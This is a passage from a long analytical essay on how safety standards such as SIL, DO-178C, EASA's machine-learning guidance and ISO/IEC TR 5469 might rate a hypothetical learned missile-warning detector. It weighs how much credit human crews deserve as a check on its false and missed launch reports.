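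An armed service would have the resources for that. Evidence from actual operations would come far too slowly, because at one false report every five years, the first 29 would take 145 years to arrive.

The trials may also not resemble a real warning, which is the harder problem. Bridges doubts that any drill can reproduce the stress of a real alarm, and recommends doubling the error rate seen in drills. An owner who wants to claim 90% must then demonstrate 95%, which takes 59 faultless trials, and a claim of 99% takes 598. Doubling is a rule of thumb for an operator facing a plant upset, and nobody knows whether it is close to right for people who think missiles may be about to hit their families.

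It is also unclear which way a simulator biases crews' responses. Crews know that a mistake won't start a war, so they may dismiss a report more calmly than they would in a real situation. Or they may accept it too readily, because exercises usually include an attack and dismissing it would spoil the exercise. Analysts can at least estimate the second effect by running many sessions without an attack.

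The choice of false reports matters just as much. If the simulator shows sunlight on cloud 299 times, the crews will learn to recognise sunlight on cloud, and the result will apply only to that kind of false report. The most important false report may come from something that neither the detector's developers nor the exercise planners have thought of. The multiplication in the worked example also requires trials in which the radar has failed to contradict the detector. Easy cases with an empty radar screen would give the wrong number for that calculation.

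Twenty-nine well-designed trials are therefore good evidence for a factor of ten against the kinds of false report they included. I would be much more hesitant to accept 299 trials as proof of a factor of 100, because the doubt about whether the simulator resembles real conditions is then greater than the statistical doubt that the extra trials remove.

### When no alarm sounds

None of this credit is available for a missed launch, because HSE's definition of an alarm function requires an alarm before the operator's response, and a missed launch produces no alarm.

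Process operators sometimes find trouble without an alarm, by walking round the plant. Bridges lets analysts count this, but they must add the time since the last round to the response time. If rounds are four hours apart, the operator may find the problem up to four hours late. A missile would land long before then, so the crew would need to search the sky independently every few minutes, and would then have little need for the detector.

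If a radar later raises its own alarm, the analyst credits the radar and the crew together as one protection layer and must not count the crew again as a safeguard on the detector.

A false launch report causes harm only if both the detector and the crew go wrong, so their failure probabilities multiply, but a real launch goes unreported if either one fails. Suppose the detector misses one launch in 20 and the crew fail to pass on one true report in ten. The chance that a launch goes unreported is 5% plus a tenth of the remaining 95%, which is 14.5%. The detector alone, at 5%, would fall in the SIL 1 band, but the detector and crew together fail too often for any SIL.

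A change that increases the credit for one failure can also reduce the credit for the other. A crew that learns to reject more false reports will probably also reject more real ones, unless it has better evidence to tell them apart.

### Whether ten is more than a convention

A supporter of crew credit can fairly object that the limit of ten didn't come from observing operators. Ten is where the SIL 1 band begins, and HSE notes that IEC 61511 largely stops applying below SIL 1. IEC sets the same limit for an ordinary control computer not built to the standard, even though a computer doesn't get tired or frightened. The limit seems to reflect where the standard's requirements begin rather than how reliably people can respond to alarms.

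A fixed cap also gives operators the same credit whether they have ten minutes to diagnose a problem or 40. Bridges cites older data from nuclear control rooms suggesting that the chance of a correct diagnosis is 90% with ten minutes and 99% with 40. On this view, a highly trained crew with good independent sensors should get more credit, and the cap leads companies to spend money on automatic checks that may add failures of their own.

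The defence of the cap is that a company can claim a risk reduction factor above ten if it builds the alarm to a SIL and verifies the operator's performance. The default is low because engineers who work from a desk tend to overestimate how reliably operators respond. Chambers found that claims for human reliability were often optimistic, that companies rarely analysed the operator's task in detail, and that they used data from situations unlike their own. After the Buncefield fuel depot explosion in 2005, tank-filling operations that had depended on operators both to control the process and to catch its errors gained an automatic final layer of protection.

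Equipment also limits how much risk reduction can be claimed. The example calculations in *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, a conference paper on alarm design, put the hardware's share of the failure probability at 0.045 for an ordinary control system and 0.024 for SIL-rated equipment. Even an operator who never erred could reduce risk by a factor of no more than about 22 with the ordinary system or 42 with the SIL-rated equipment.

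The number ten is also close to what specialists estimate for good conditions. Bridges and Clark expect an operator to fail about once in 20 alarms if the company has optimised every factor, from lighting to fatigue, and they round this up to one in ten.

So the cap is a convention, but a reasonable one for plants. For the missile crew, I think the more likely mistake is to assume that every crew qualifies for the factor of ten. Bridges works through a case in which operators are slightly tired, have no set rules for spoken messages and practise the response twice a year. He calculates a failure probability of 0.079, which just qualifies for the factor of ten because he allows no credit above 0.1. That calculation assumes normal stress. His multiplier of two for high stress would raise the probability to 0.158, and his multiplier of five for the stress of a direct threat would raise it to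 about 0.4. If the missile crew resembled those operators in other respects, either multiplier would disqualify them from the factor of ten, and the plausibility check would go back to an illustrative SIL 3.

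## The case for giving no credit to the human decision

Under a no-credit rule, a safety analyst rates the example missile-warning detector as if everyone acted on whatever it reported, however well trained they are. The crew can stay at their posts, but their judgment does not lower the software's criticality level. Other equipment may still count as a safeguard. If there is none, the illustrative rating for a false launch report is level A on the aviation scale, or index 1 on the US military's.

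An analyst can give the crew no credit without believing that they are useless. The NRC's analysis of digital alarm panels can also start with no credit, but the plant's owner may then use evidence to justify some. Under a strict no-credit rule, evidence about the crew would make no difference.

The writers closest to this view mostly discuss the promise to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must decide on any use of nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some version of this promise, but they have not agreed on definitions or on limits to how AI tools may be used. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, called the principle necessary but "clearly insufficient" to prevent every kind of accident. Kahn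 (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay on automation bias, wrote that the principle creates "a false sense of security". None of these writers proposes a criticality level, but their work supplies premises for four arguments against crediting the crew.

### The harm is larger than the scales allow for

Level A, aviation's top grade, covers both the loss of an airliner and a nuclear war, which could kill hundreds of thousands of times as many people. If worse harm should be less probable, then level A is already too weak for the detector, and nobody should use the crew as a reason to assign a lower level.

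As a rough calculation, suppose an airliner carries 300 people, a nuclear war would kill 100 million, and the tolerable probability should fall in proportion to the deaths. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic failure becomes 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, or once in 38 billion years. If the crew and their commanders cut the risk by a factor of 1,000, the detector's permitted failure rate would still be over 300 times lower than aviation's. An analyst could therefore trust the crew to reduce the risk and still keep the detector at an illustrative level A.

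Regulators need not accept that proportion. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) suggested keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in ten million per year, about 88 times stricter than aviation's figure. Even then, people would have to stop all but one in about 8,800 false reports for the level B figure to meet the target, and the target covers every cause of an accidental launch, not only false reports.

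In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) describes the standard for accuracy and reliability in nuclear operations as "absolute" and thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle. Shanahan is a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

The severity of an accidental war is a good reason to keep the software at level A, but a poor reason to treat the crew's contribution as zero. Severity is not evidence of how often crews catch mistakes. And if an accidental war would be worse than any plane crash, a safeguard that halves the risk of war is worth more than one that halves the risk of a crash.

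### A missed launch leaves nothing to correct

When the detector misses a launch, the crew has no report to correct. The detector's developers have to work to the stricter of two levels, one for missed launches and one for false reports, so a crew's skill at rejecting false reports cannot bring the software below the level that missed launches require.

The screen may also show a wrong label, which is worse than showing nothing. Saltini warned in a 2023 commentary for the European Leadership Network, a group of former and serving European leaders, that a neural network might misclassify incoming missiles as a meteor. If the screen showed that label, the crew would have a reason to ignore the missiles.

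Such mistakes are hard to rule out because there is so little real data on nuclear attacks. Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang explained in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) that an algorithm trained on simulations can learn patterns found only in the simulations. A detector trained on simulated mass attacks might, for example, fail to recognise a single missile from an unexpected place. Klare and Liang consider it premature to rely on such algorithms even for pattern analysis in early warning.

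This is the strongest of the four arguments because it doesn't depend on how well crews perform. However, other sensors could still justify a lower rating, and the harm from a missed launch depends on what the country would have done with the warning. A missed launch does less harm to a state with submarines that can retaliate after an attack than to one that must fire its missiles before they are destroyed in their silos.

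### One error can defeat both the detector and the crew

If a crew sees only the detector's processed output, an error in that output can mislead them. The detector and crew then count as one safeguard, and the crew's decision earns no extra credit.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines an extreme case in which an automated chain begins with satellites and radars and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to a national leader. The leader is a human in the loop but has no other information, and Lin finds the arrangement "hardly reassuring". He thinks an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the training tape that caused a 1979 American false alarm for a real attack, because only someone who looked beyond the sensor data could have told the difference.

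People can be a useful check if they see the original evidence. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point out that researchers trying to fool AI systems have found mistakes that a person would easily avoid. A crew might catch such a mistake if they saw the infrared image, but not if they saw only the word "launch". The paper also describes why an operator might go along with the machine. An operator who wrongly overrides it will be personally blamed, while one who follows it can blame the AI.

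Sources that seem independent may not be. Shanahan warns that AI in intelligence and surveillance systems could influence nuclear decisions without the leaders' knowledge. A crew might check the detector against an intelligence report without knowing that a similar model helped produce the report.

Civil regulators already refuse credit to operators who have no independent information. Supporters of the no-credit rule can extend this to a crew with a working radar only if the experimental evidence on over-reliance shows that people follow the detector even when the radar contradicts it.

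### Credit may weaken the crew that earned it

When an analyst credits the crew, the programme can build its software to a lower level, and programmes short of money and time tend to do so. After the detector has been right for a few years, managers may see the crew as another possible saving and cut posts, training or the time for checking. The software's lower level would then depend on a crew that no longer has the people, training or time the analyst assumed, and granting no credit at the start would have been safer.

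In *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command*, Rautenbach (2022) described greater automation as "pre-delegating" authority to flawed machines, and feared that overconfidence would lead states to do it too early. Klare and Liang want the United States to keep its several levels of human oversight when it replaces its old command systems, and to leave out software functions it doesn't need.

Press reports about the war in Gaza, which Amoroso and colleagues cite, suggest that human review can become cursory. One anonymous source said that automation had raised the Israeli military's output from 50 potential targets a year to 100 a day. Another reported normally spending about 20 seconds reviewing each suggestion from a system called Lavender. If these accounts are accurate, people still had to approve each target but had little chance to judge it. Missile warnings are much rarer, so a warning crew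 would be more likely to lose staff and practice than to face a queue of reports.

However, the no-credit rule could make it easier to shrink crews. If the safety analysis gives the crew no credit, managers can halve the crew without changing the detector's rating. A nuclear plant's owner who takes credit for operators has to assume a minimum crew and protect the conditions behind the claim. The danger of shrinking crews therefore supports giving credit under strict conditions at least as well as it supports giving none.

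### Stricter standards or a moratorium

Most of these writers would allow learned software in early warning under stricter standards. Saltini and Pan want states to estimate the probability of an accidental launch with an event tree, a diagram that traces a fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Their example starts with an AI generating false threat data. Backup systems may correct the data, operators may find the mistake by checking the source, or both may fail and the false threat may lead to a recommendation to strike. The operators' check has its own probability, so Saltini and Pan give people credit, but only as much as someone can estimate. They accept that nobody may be able to make the estimate confidently, or that the lowest achievable risk may still be too high.

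Kahn also favours adoption, with thorough testing and training, because armed forces can control how their people use a system far more closely than a company can control its customers. Amoroso and colleagues ask for better design, clear responsibility and training against automation bias, preferably written into a treaty. Shanahan does not want to halt adoption, but would accept prohibitions if careful evaluation showed they were necessary. Kimball wants binding rules that keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority and keep AI out of target selection, and the example detector would comply with both rules.

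Saltini went further in a 2023 commentary and called for a moratorium, asking all nine nuclear-armed states to stop putting neural networks into critical parts of nuclear command until the technology was fully explainable and its limitations solved. Later in the piece she set an easier condition, saying the moratorium could end once there were robust criteria for deployment or substantial improvements in interpretability and reliability. The moratorium would probably cover the example detector if it used a neural network.

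Saltini's longer report, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), proposed a narrower moratorium, covering only high-risk models, which states would identify with a scoring system. For the rest, it recommended talks on retaining human control. A year later, Saltini and Pan argued against relying on bans on particular types of AI, because such bans do not guarantee that the risk stays below any stated figure.

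Current diplomatic proposals would not prohibit an advisory detector. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 urges nuclear-weapon states to affirm that AI in their command systems will remain under human control and will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, American and Chinese experts proposed red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems (The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

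### Whether the rule amounts to a ban

An opponent can reply that learned software may be unable to reach the top level, level A. The tests for that level were designed for code written by hand, and a learned detector is a large set of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. If no learned detector can pass, then always requiring level A bans them all, and supporters of the requirement should defend it as a ban. The strength of this objection depends on what learned software can be shown to do, which engineers still dispute.

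Some supporters would rather not depend on a detector if nobody can show that it is safe enough without its crew. A ban on such detectors would still leave the crew with warning software. Saltini reports that nuclear-armed states already use older, rule-based systems, though she notes that these do badly in unpredictable situations.

Lin also objects that nobody could verify an international ban. Inspectors can see missile silos by satellite, but they cannot tell what a computer does without viewing the code it is running, which a determined state could disguise. Saltini cites the American halt to nuclear tests in 1992 as a precedent for a moratorium, but a nuclear explosion is much easier to detect from abroad than a software update. Lin's objection applies to treaties, but a country can set criticality levels for its own detectors without foreign inspectors, and Lin himself recommends self-imposed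 limits.

Rautenbach agreed that keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether would do much to prevent accidental use of nuclear weapons, but thought it unrealistic because the pressure to modernise was too strong. That pressure may have eased, at least in Washington. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a 2026 interview, Scharre and Depp said that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

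### What a ban would give up

Lin mainly argues that states should weigh benefits as well as risks, one application at a time. He thinks it absurd to let AI decide on a launch and uncontroversial to let it complete words in a report. Using AI to combine data from warning sensors falls between the two. It might resolve conflicting signals faster, or it might produce more false signs of attack. The danger also depends on a country's forces and plans, because a false warning matters most for a state that would launch before the first missile landed.

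He lists six conditions that make using AI in nuclear systems less risky. He does not apply them to a missile detector, so the answers below are illustrative.

| Lin's condition | Does the example detector meet it? |
|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | No |
| Businesses are pursuing something similar | Partly, since image recognition is common |
| People have time to review the output | Barely, since they have minutes |
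| Someone can check the output against clear facts | Yes for test launches, but perhaps too late in an attack |
| The rest of the system works without it | Yes, if other sensors and older software stay in service |
| Independent safeguards can limit the worst failure | Only if something else can expose a false report in time |

Lin says the conditions cannot be added up on a single scale, but that a use makes more sense when it meets more of them. The detector looks like a risky use that good engineering could improve. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, recommends some of that engineering, including independent sources of information and warning systems that still work when the AI fails.

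CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Scharre and Depp, 2024) argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and detection, if states implement it properly. Suppose today's software gives three false launch reports a year and a learned detector would give one every five years. Crews would accept fewer false reports with the learned detector unless they became at least 15 times as likely to accept each one. An analyst following the no-credit rule never makes this comparison, because the rating depends on the harm the detector could cause, not on the performance of the software it would replace. A government that followed the rule could therefore keep the more dangerous system.

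The benefit depends partly on how far crews come to trust the better detector, and on whether it misses more launches than the old one. It also depends on how much time leaders have to decide. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, expects AI in early warning to give them longer. Amoroso and colleagues reply that checking the AI's answer may use up the time it saves. If the detector reported a launch two minutes sooner but its answer took three minutes longer to check than that of today's software, leaders would lose a minute. Whether leaders gain time would depend on what a crew can check in those minutes.

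A moratorium would also slow down learning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a journal roundtable, suggests that AI's effect on stability may change as people gain knowledge and experience of the systems. But armed forces could gain some of that experience without the risk by running a learned detector alongside the real warning system and not showing the detector's reports to the crew.

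### People have rejected false warnings

In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of five American missiles to be false and did not report an attack. This case does not refute supporters of the no-credit rule, because they claim only that analysts should not count on people to help. But they still have to explain why a safeguard that has worked deserves no weight.

One explanation is that Petrov had advantages a future crew may lack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, notes that he had only one alarm to weigh and time to doubt it. Messmer adds that he knew the warning system was new and relatively untested. A crew whose detector had been right for years would not have that reason to doubt it. Messmer also cites the US Patriot missile defences, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although operators were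 in the loop.

The historical record is also too short to justify giving the human decision much credit by itself. If crews and commanders had rejected all of ten serious false warnings, their chance of accepting the next one could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The cases were not alike, so their value as evidence depends on what each crew could see besides the warning.

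## The case that assurance levels do not fit learned detectors

The views described so far differ on how much the crew's judgement should lower the detector's criticality level, but they all assume that a higher level makes the software safer. Critics of levels doubt this for learned software. A team could build the detector to level A, pass every audit and still not know how often it will mistake sunlight for a missile. If so, it matters little whether the crew's judgement lowers the level from A to C.

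Aviation's own standards bodies accept part of this criticism. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee's first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" to certify AI. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the committee found those standards inadequate and concluded that developers would need new ways to show compliance.

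### What DO-178C requires at each level

RTCA's DO-178C is the current edition of the guidelines for aviation's software assurance levels. It consists largely of objectives, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements. At higher levels, developers must meet more objectives, and someone other than the author must do more of the checking.

| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise in the code |
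|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Every condition that can by itself change a decision |
| B | 69 | 18 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

Many of the objectives concern the steps from requirements to code. Suppose the map must show each launch within ten kilometres of its true position. Developers break this requirement into smaller ones for converting image positions to map positions, write code for each, and record which code implements which requirement. A reviewer can use these records to find requirements that nobody implemented or code that nobody asked for. At level D, nobody has to review the code itself.

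Developers also write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. Suppose the software displays "launch" if the score is at least 0.8 and the camera is working. One test in which both conditions are true runs the display instruction, which is enough for level C. Level B also requires a test in which the software does not display the word. Level A requires three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the score too low, and one with only the camera broken.

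This works well for code that people wrote as a series of decisions. If a programmer forgot to check the camera, a reviewer would find a requirement with no matching code, and the third test would fail.

### How a network can pass and still be wrong

A neural network's code contains very few decisions. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, replaces negative totals with zero and repeats this through many layers. The main decision is whether a total is negative. A single image produces many totals, almost certainly some negative and some positive, so one test could run every statement and take every branch. That would satisfy level A's coverage requirement whatever the image showed.

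The network stores what it has learned in its weights. A copy of the detector with random weights would run the same code as the trained one, so a test that covers all the code in one would cover all of it in the other, even though the random copy can't tell a missile from a cloud. Reviewers also can't trace weights to requirements, because no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.0173 rather than 0.0174. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the standard their committee is drafting, lists both problems: people cannot directly understand a learned model's design, and its details do not trace directly to the system's purpose.

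The random copy would still fail under DO-178C, because developers must also test software against its top-level requirements, such as detecting 95 of every 100 launches. But the guidelines don't specify how many images to use, how to choose them or how confident developers must be in the result, all of which determine how much the test proves. Moving from level C to level A adds nine objectives, mostly about the design and the code, although the code was the easy part of the network to get right.

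A defender of levels can fairly answer that hand-written detectors misclassify things too. A program that reports every spot above a fixed brightness will report glints that exceed it, even if its developers met all 71 objectives. The problem comes partly from the task, and machine learning makes it worse. An engineer can read a brightness rule and predict that it will report glints. Nobody can read a learned detector's weights that way, so engineers have to find its mistakes by testing it.

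The car industry uses separate standards for the two problems. ISO 26262 covers whether engineers implemented a specified function correctly, and ISO 21448 covers whether the specified function is safe enough, according to a presentation by Critical Systems Labs, a safety engineering company. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, concludes that it cannot give detailed requirements, for either the process or the product, that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Instead, it sets out principles for arguing the safety of each project, which is close to what the critics of levels want.

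### EASA's two scales

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has kept assurance levels for learned software and added a second scale. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (second issue, March 2024) assigns each system an "AI level" based on how people and software divide authority.

| AI level | Division of authority |
|---|---|
| 1A | The software augments what a person can do, and the person decides and acts |
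| 1B | The software helps a person choose a decision or action, and the person decides and acts |
| 2A | The software can choose and carry out actions to help with a person's task, and the person can override it |
| 2B | The same, but the person and the software work jointly on a shared task |
| 3A | The software decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard |
| 3B | The software decides and acts without supervision |

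The example detector would be at AI level 1A, because it interprets images for the crew and leaves the decisions and actions to them. If it also recommended a response, it would be at 1B.

The DAL depends on the harm a failure could cause, and the AI level depends on who has authority, so a system with a low AI level can still need a high DAL. A program that suggests radio frequencies to a pilot and one that warns a crew of incoming missiles could both be level 1, although an error in the first is usually a nuisance and an error in the second could help start a war. The label "1A" is also not evidence for crediting the crew. Both scales affect how much of EASA's guidance a developer has to follow.

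EASA also limits the DAL of learned components. The detector's developers would use supervised learning, which trains on examples people have labelled. For now, EASA will not accept a supervised learning component that contains items at DAL A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it accepts only level D. EASA limits supervised learning because there is little operational experience with EASA's guidance and because developers do not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the top levels. It plans to revisit this limit as experience grows.

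Developers are not allowed to avoid the limit by reducing the level of items inside a learned component. For example, they could not use ARP 4754's allowance for independent parts to justify a lower level for two networks that check each other inside one component. This restriction seems sensible because networks trained on similar images may make similar mistakes.

EASA's limit on learned software can rule it out for tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives seeing in poor visibility as an example of such a task. The limit also partly supports the critics, because EASA does not yet trust anyone to show that learned software is good enough where the harm is worst. But EASA uses the assurance level to decide where learned software may be used, which would make no sense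 if levels meant nothing.

### Learning assurance

Within the limit, EASA wants developers to add learning assurance to ordinary development assurance. Learning assurance is planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required on data not used to train it. In an earlier draft of the paper, EASA held that development assurance could not address learned parts at all. In the final version, EASA holds only that the methods need significant changes.

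Developers first describe the conditions in which the whole system has to work, called its operational domain, and give a more detailed description for the learned component. The operational domain might list the regions the detector watches, the seasons and the types of missile, while the detailed description might give the range of brightness, blur and noise in the images. Developers use both to choose training and test data, and later to check whether the images in service still fall within the range. They could then notice that an ageing camera had become too noisy for the detector. A missile of an unlisted type would be harder to notice, because its image might be within every range.

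Next, the developers have to show that the model's performance will carry over to new images (generalisation). If they test it on *n* independent images without a false alarm, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The example detector examines about 3.2 million images a year, so a year without a false alarm would show a rate of no more than about three a year. Showing a rate of no more than one every five years would take 15 years of images, although recordings from several satellites could supply them sooner. To show with the same confidence that the detector catches at least 95% of launches, the developers would need 59 detections in a row, as in the crew trials.

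An armed service could collect that much data, but the calculation is valid only if the images are independent and resemble those the detector will receive in use. Ten images of the same sunlit cloud, taken over 100 seconds, are closer to one test than to ten, and nobody has a sample of surprise attacks to test on.

EASA also wants explainability, which it defines as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, at the right time, about how the system produced its result. An engineer investigating a false alarm may want to know which pixels raised the score. A crew with only minutes might prefer to see the spot's track across the last few images. An explanation can be accurate even when the result is wrong. If the detector reported a glint as a missile because the glint was bright and appeared to move, the crew could read that explanation on the screen and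 still believe the report.

EASA concedes that some of its objectives may not be achievable with current technology. If developers can't understand a model's inner workings well enough, they may have to deal with the remaining risk in some other way.

### Where the rules stand in 2026

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is still turning it into rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, call for the agency to propose a general framework and generic ways to comply with it, then adapt the rules for each part of aviation. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that the proposal was meant to prepare for AI that assists people or works in a team with them.

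EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. EASA's announcement does not mention the limit on DALs. In September, EASA (2026) summarised its work for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, listing the 2025 proposal but no final rules.

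This work does not appear to have produced a certified advisory system yet. Dubois reported in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (2024) that, according to EASA's AI programme manager, the framework made it possible to certify a level 1 system in 2025. EASA's September 2026 summary does not mention one.

The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is also unfinished. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 description of the draft, the first issue will cover only models trained on labelled data before deployment and then left unchanged. Developers cannot use the standard for a learned component if the safety assessment gives it a level above C. EASA sets the same limit for aircraft, but for air traffic control the draft would allow learned software one level higher than EASA does.

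The first SAE ballot on the draft received about 1,800 comments. The committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 page now lists a target of 31 December 2026.

The committee has left human factors out of the standard's first issue and is preparing a separate report on them. The standard will therefore not settle whether a learned detector can have a lower assurance level because the crew makes the final decision. The US military's unfinished guidance on machine learning and the nuclear regulators' principles for AI do not settle this either.

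### Grading AI by its role in a safety function

ISO and IEC have tried a different kind of grade for industrial systems. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), which is identical to their technical report TR 5469, suggests that engineers first choose a usage level that describes what the AI does.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
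| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where the function that uses it can make automatic decisions |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, where that function cannot make automatic decisions, as in diagnosis |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the system, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions by the function it helped develop |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
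| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it |

They then choose a technology class. In Class I, existing safety standards are enough. In Class II, they are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods to fill the gap. In Class III, no known methods would fill it. One detector can have components in different classes. The software libraries that multiply the weights could be in Class I, while a deep-learning model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

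The example detector's usage level depends on which failure the analyst considers. A missed launch fits A2, because reporting real launches is part of the safety function and people make the decisions. A false launch report is more like a demand on the safeguards behind the detector, as in the process industry's calculation. That fits usage level C, which the drafters illustrate with an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act.

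Giving the AI an advisory role helps less than its supporters might expect. The drafters knew of no adequate methods for a Class III model at any usage level from A1 to C, so taking away its power to decide would not make it acceptable. Engineers can use existing methods for every class only at level D, where the detector could not affect the warning and would be useless. The detector's developers would therefore have to show that their model belongs in Class II. They might manage this for familiar missiles in ordinary weather, but it would be much harder for an attack unlike anything in the training data. The drafters warn that a model is wrong if its training data leaves out important cases, and that adding more examples of common cases can steer it away from rare but real ones.

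Usage levels do not replace SILs. Engineers still calculate how much risk reduction they need, and the usage level and class help them choose what else to require of the AI.

TR 5469 is only a report, and it presents the scheme as an example. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements that engineers use alongside existing safety standards. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an outline of Part 1, the requirements will cover AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, and conventional safety functions that guard against an AI system's errors. A hand-written plausibility check on the missile detector would belong to the last group. The comment period on a draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026.

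### What levels still do

A critic might propose dropping levels and measuring how often the detector is wrong. Defenders of levels can reply that the measurement depends on the kind of work that levels control. If the developers accidentally put some of the test images in the training set, the detector will do very well on those images, and the measured error rate will be too low. An independent tester who kept the test images away from the developers would prevent this.

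Or suppose a technician installs last year's weights at one ground station. Nothing looks wrong, but the detector there makes mistakes that the developers fixed months ago. Configuration control, which means keeping exact records of the code, weights and training data in each version, would reveal the mix-up. The detector also needs plenty of ordinary code, including the code that plots launches on the map, and DO-178C suits it as well as ever.

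The assurance level determines how much of this work developers must do and how much an outsider must check. SAE International and EUROCAE keep that principle in their draft, which bases developers' objectives and the evidence they must produce on how a failure would affect safety. They also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", so they want measured performance as well as a careful process.

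The critics are right that an assurance level does not measure how often the detector misclassifies glints. The detector's developers still need one, because we can put very little trust in an error rate from a careless team.

### An error target for the detector and crew together

A programme could use both methods by assigning a level to the development process and setting a limit on the measured errors of the detector and crew as a unit. None of the standards above prescribes such a limit, so the following is one way to construct it, with invented numbers.

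The unit needs one limit for false warnings and one for missed launches. If the detector gives *f* false reports a year and the crew accept a share *a* of them, the unit passes on *f* × *a* false warnings a year. Missed launches add up as in the SIL example. If the detector misses a share *m* of launches and the crew reject a share *r* of its true reports, the unit fails to report a share *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r* of launches.

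| | False reports a year | Share the crew accept | False warnings passed on a year | Launches the detector misses | True reports the crew reject | Launches the unit fails to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current detector | 3 | 10% | 0.3 | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Improved detector | 1 | 40% | 0.4 | 3% | 5% | 7.9% |
| Improved detector, with crews trained on its mistakes | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 3% | 5% | 7.9% |

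In this example, the improved detector makes fewer errors of both kinds, but the crew trust it more and pass on more false warnings. Neither limiting the detector's errors alone nor testing the crew with the old detector would reveal this increase.

Engineers can estimate the detector's error rates from recorded images and the crew's error rates from trials. Suppose the detector produces no false reports in 15 years' worth of images, and crews reject all 29 false reports in a well-designed simulation. With 95% confidence in each limit, the detector produces at most 0.2 false reports a year and crews accept at most 10% of them. Multiplying these limits shows that crews pass on at most one false warning every 50 years on average, with at least 90% confidence because either limit could be wrong.

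That would be a good result for a test programme, but it is 20,000 times worse than the rate of one in a million years that a government tolerated in the SIL example. More testing could narrow the gap slightly, but most of the remaining reduction would have to come from other sensors and automatic checks, each of which would need its own evidence.

The trials also need the kind of false report this detector produces, but there are only three a year, so the service would have few examples to show the crews. Engineers could collect more by running old images through the detector with a lower reporting threshold, though the extra glints would probably look less like missiles than the ones that score 0.9.

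EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without verifying it this way, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA adds that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A missile crew may be able to verify some reports and have to trust others, and an error target would show how much difference their checking makes.

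### Fitting the example detector under the limit

Aviation's rules do not apply to missile warning, so these ratings are illustrative. The detector's AI level is 1A. Its DAL is A without crew credit, and B with full crew credit because of missed launches. EASA's limit excludes both DALs, so even with full crew credit the learned detector would not be accepted as the main means of warning.

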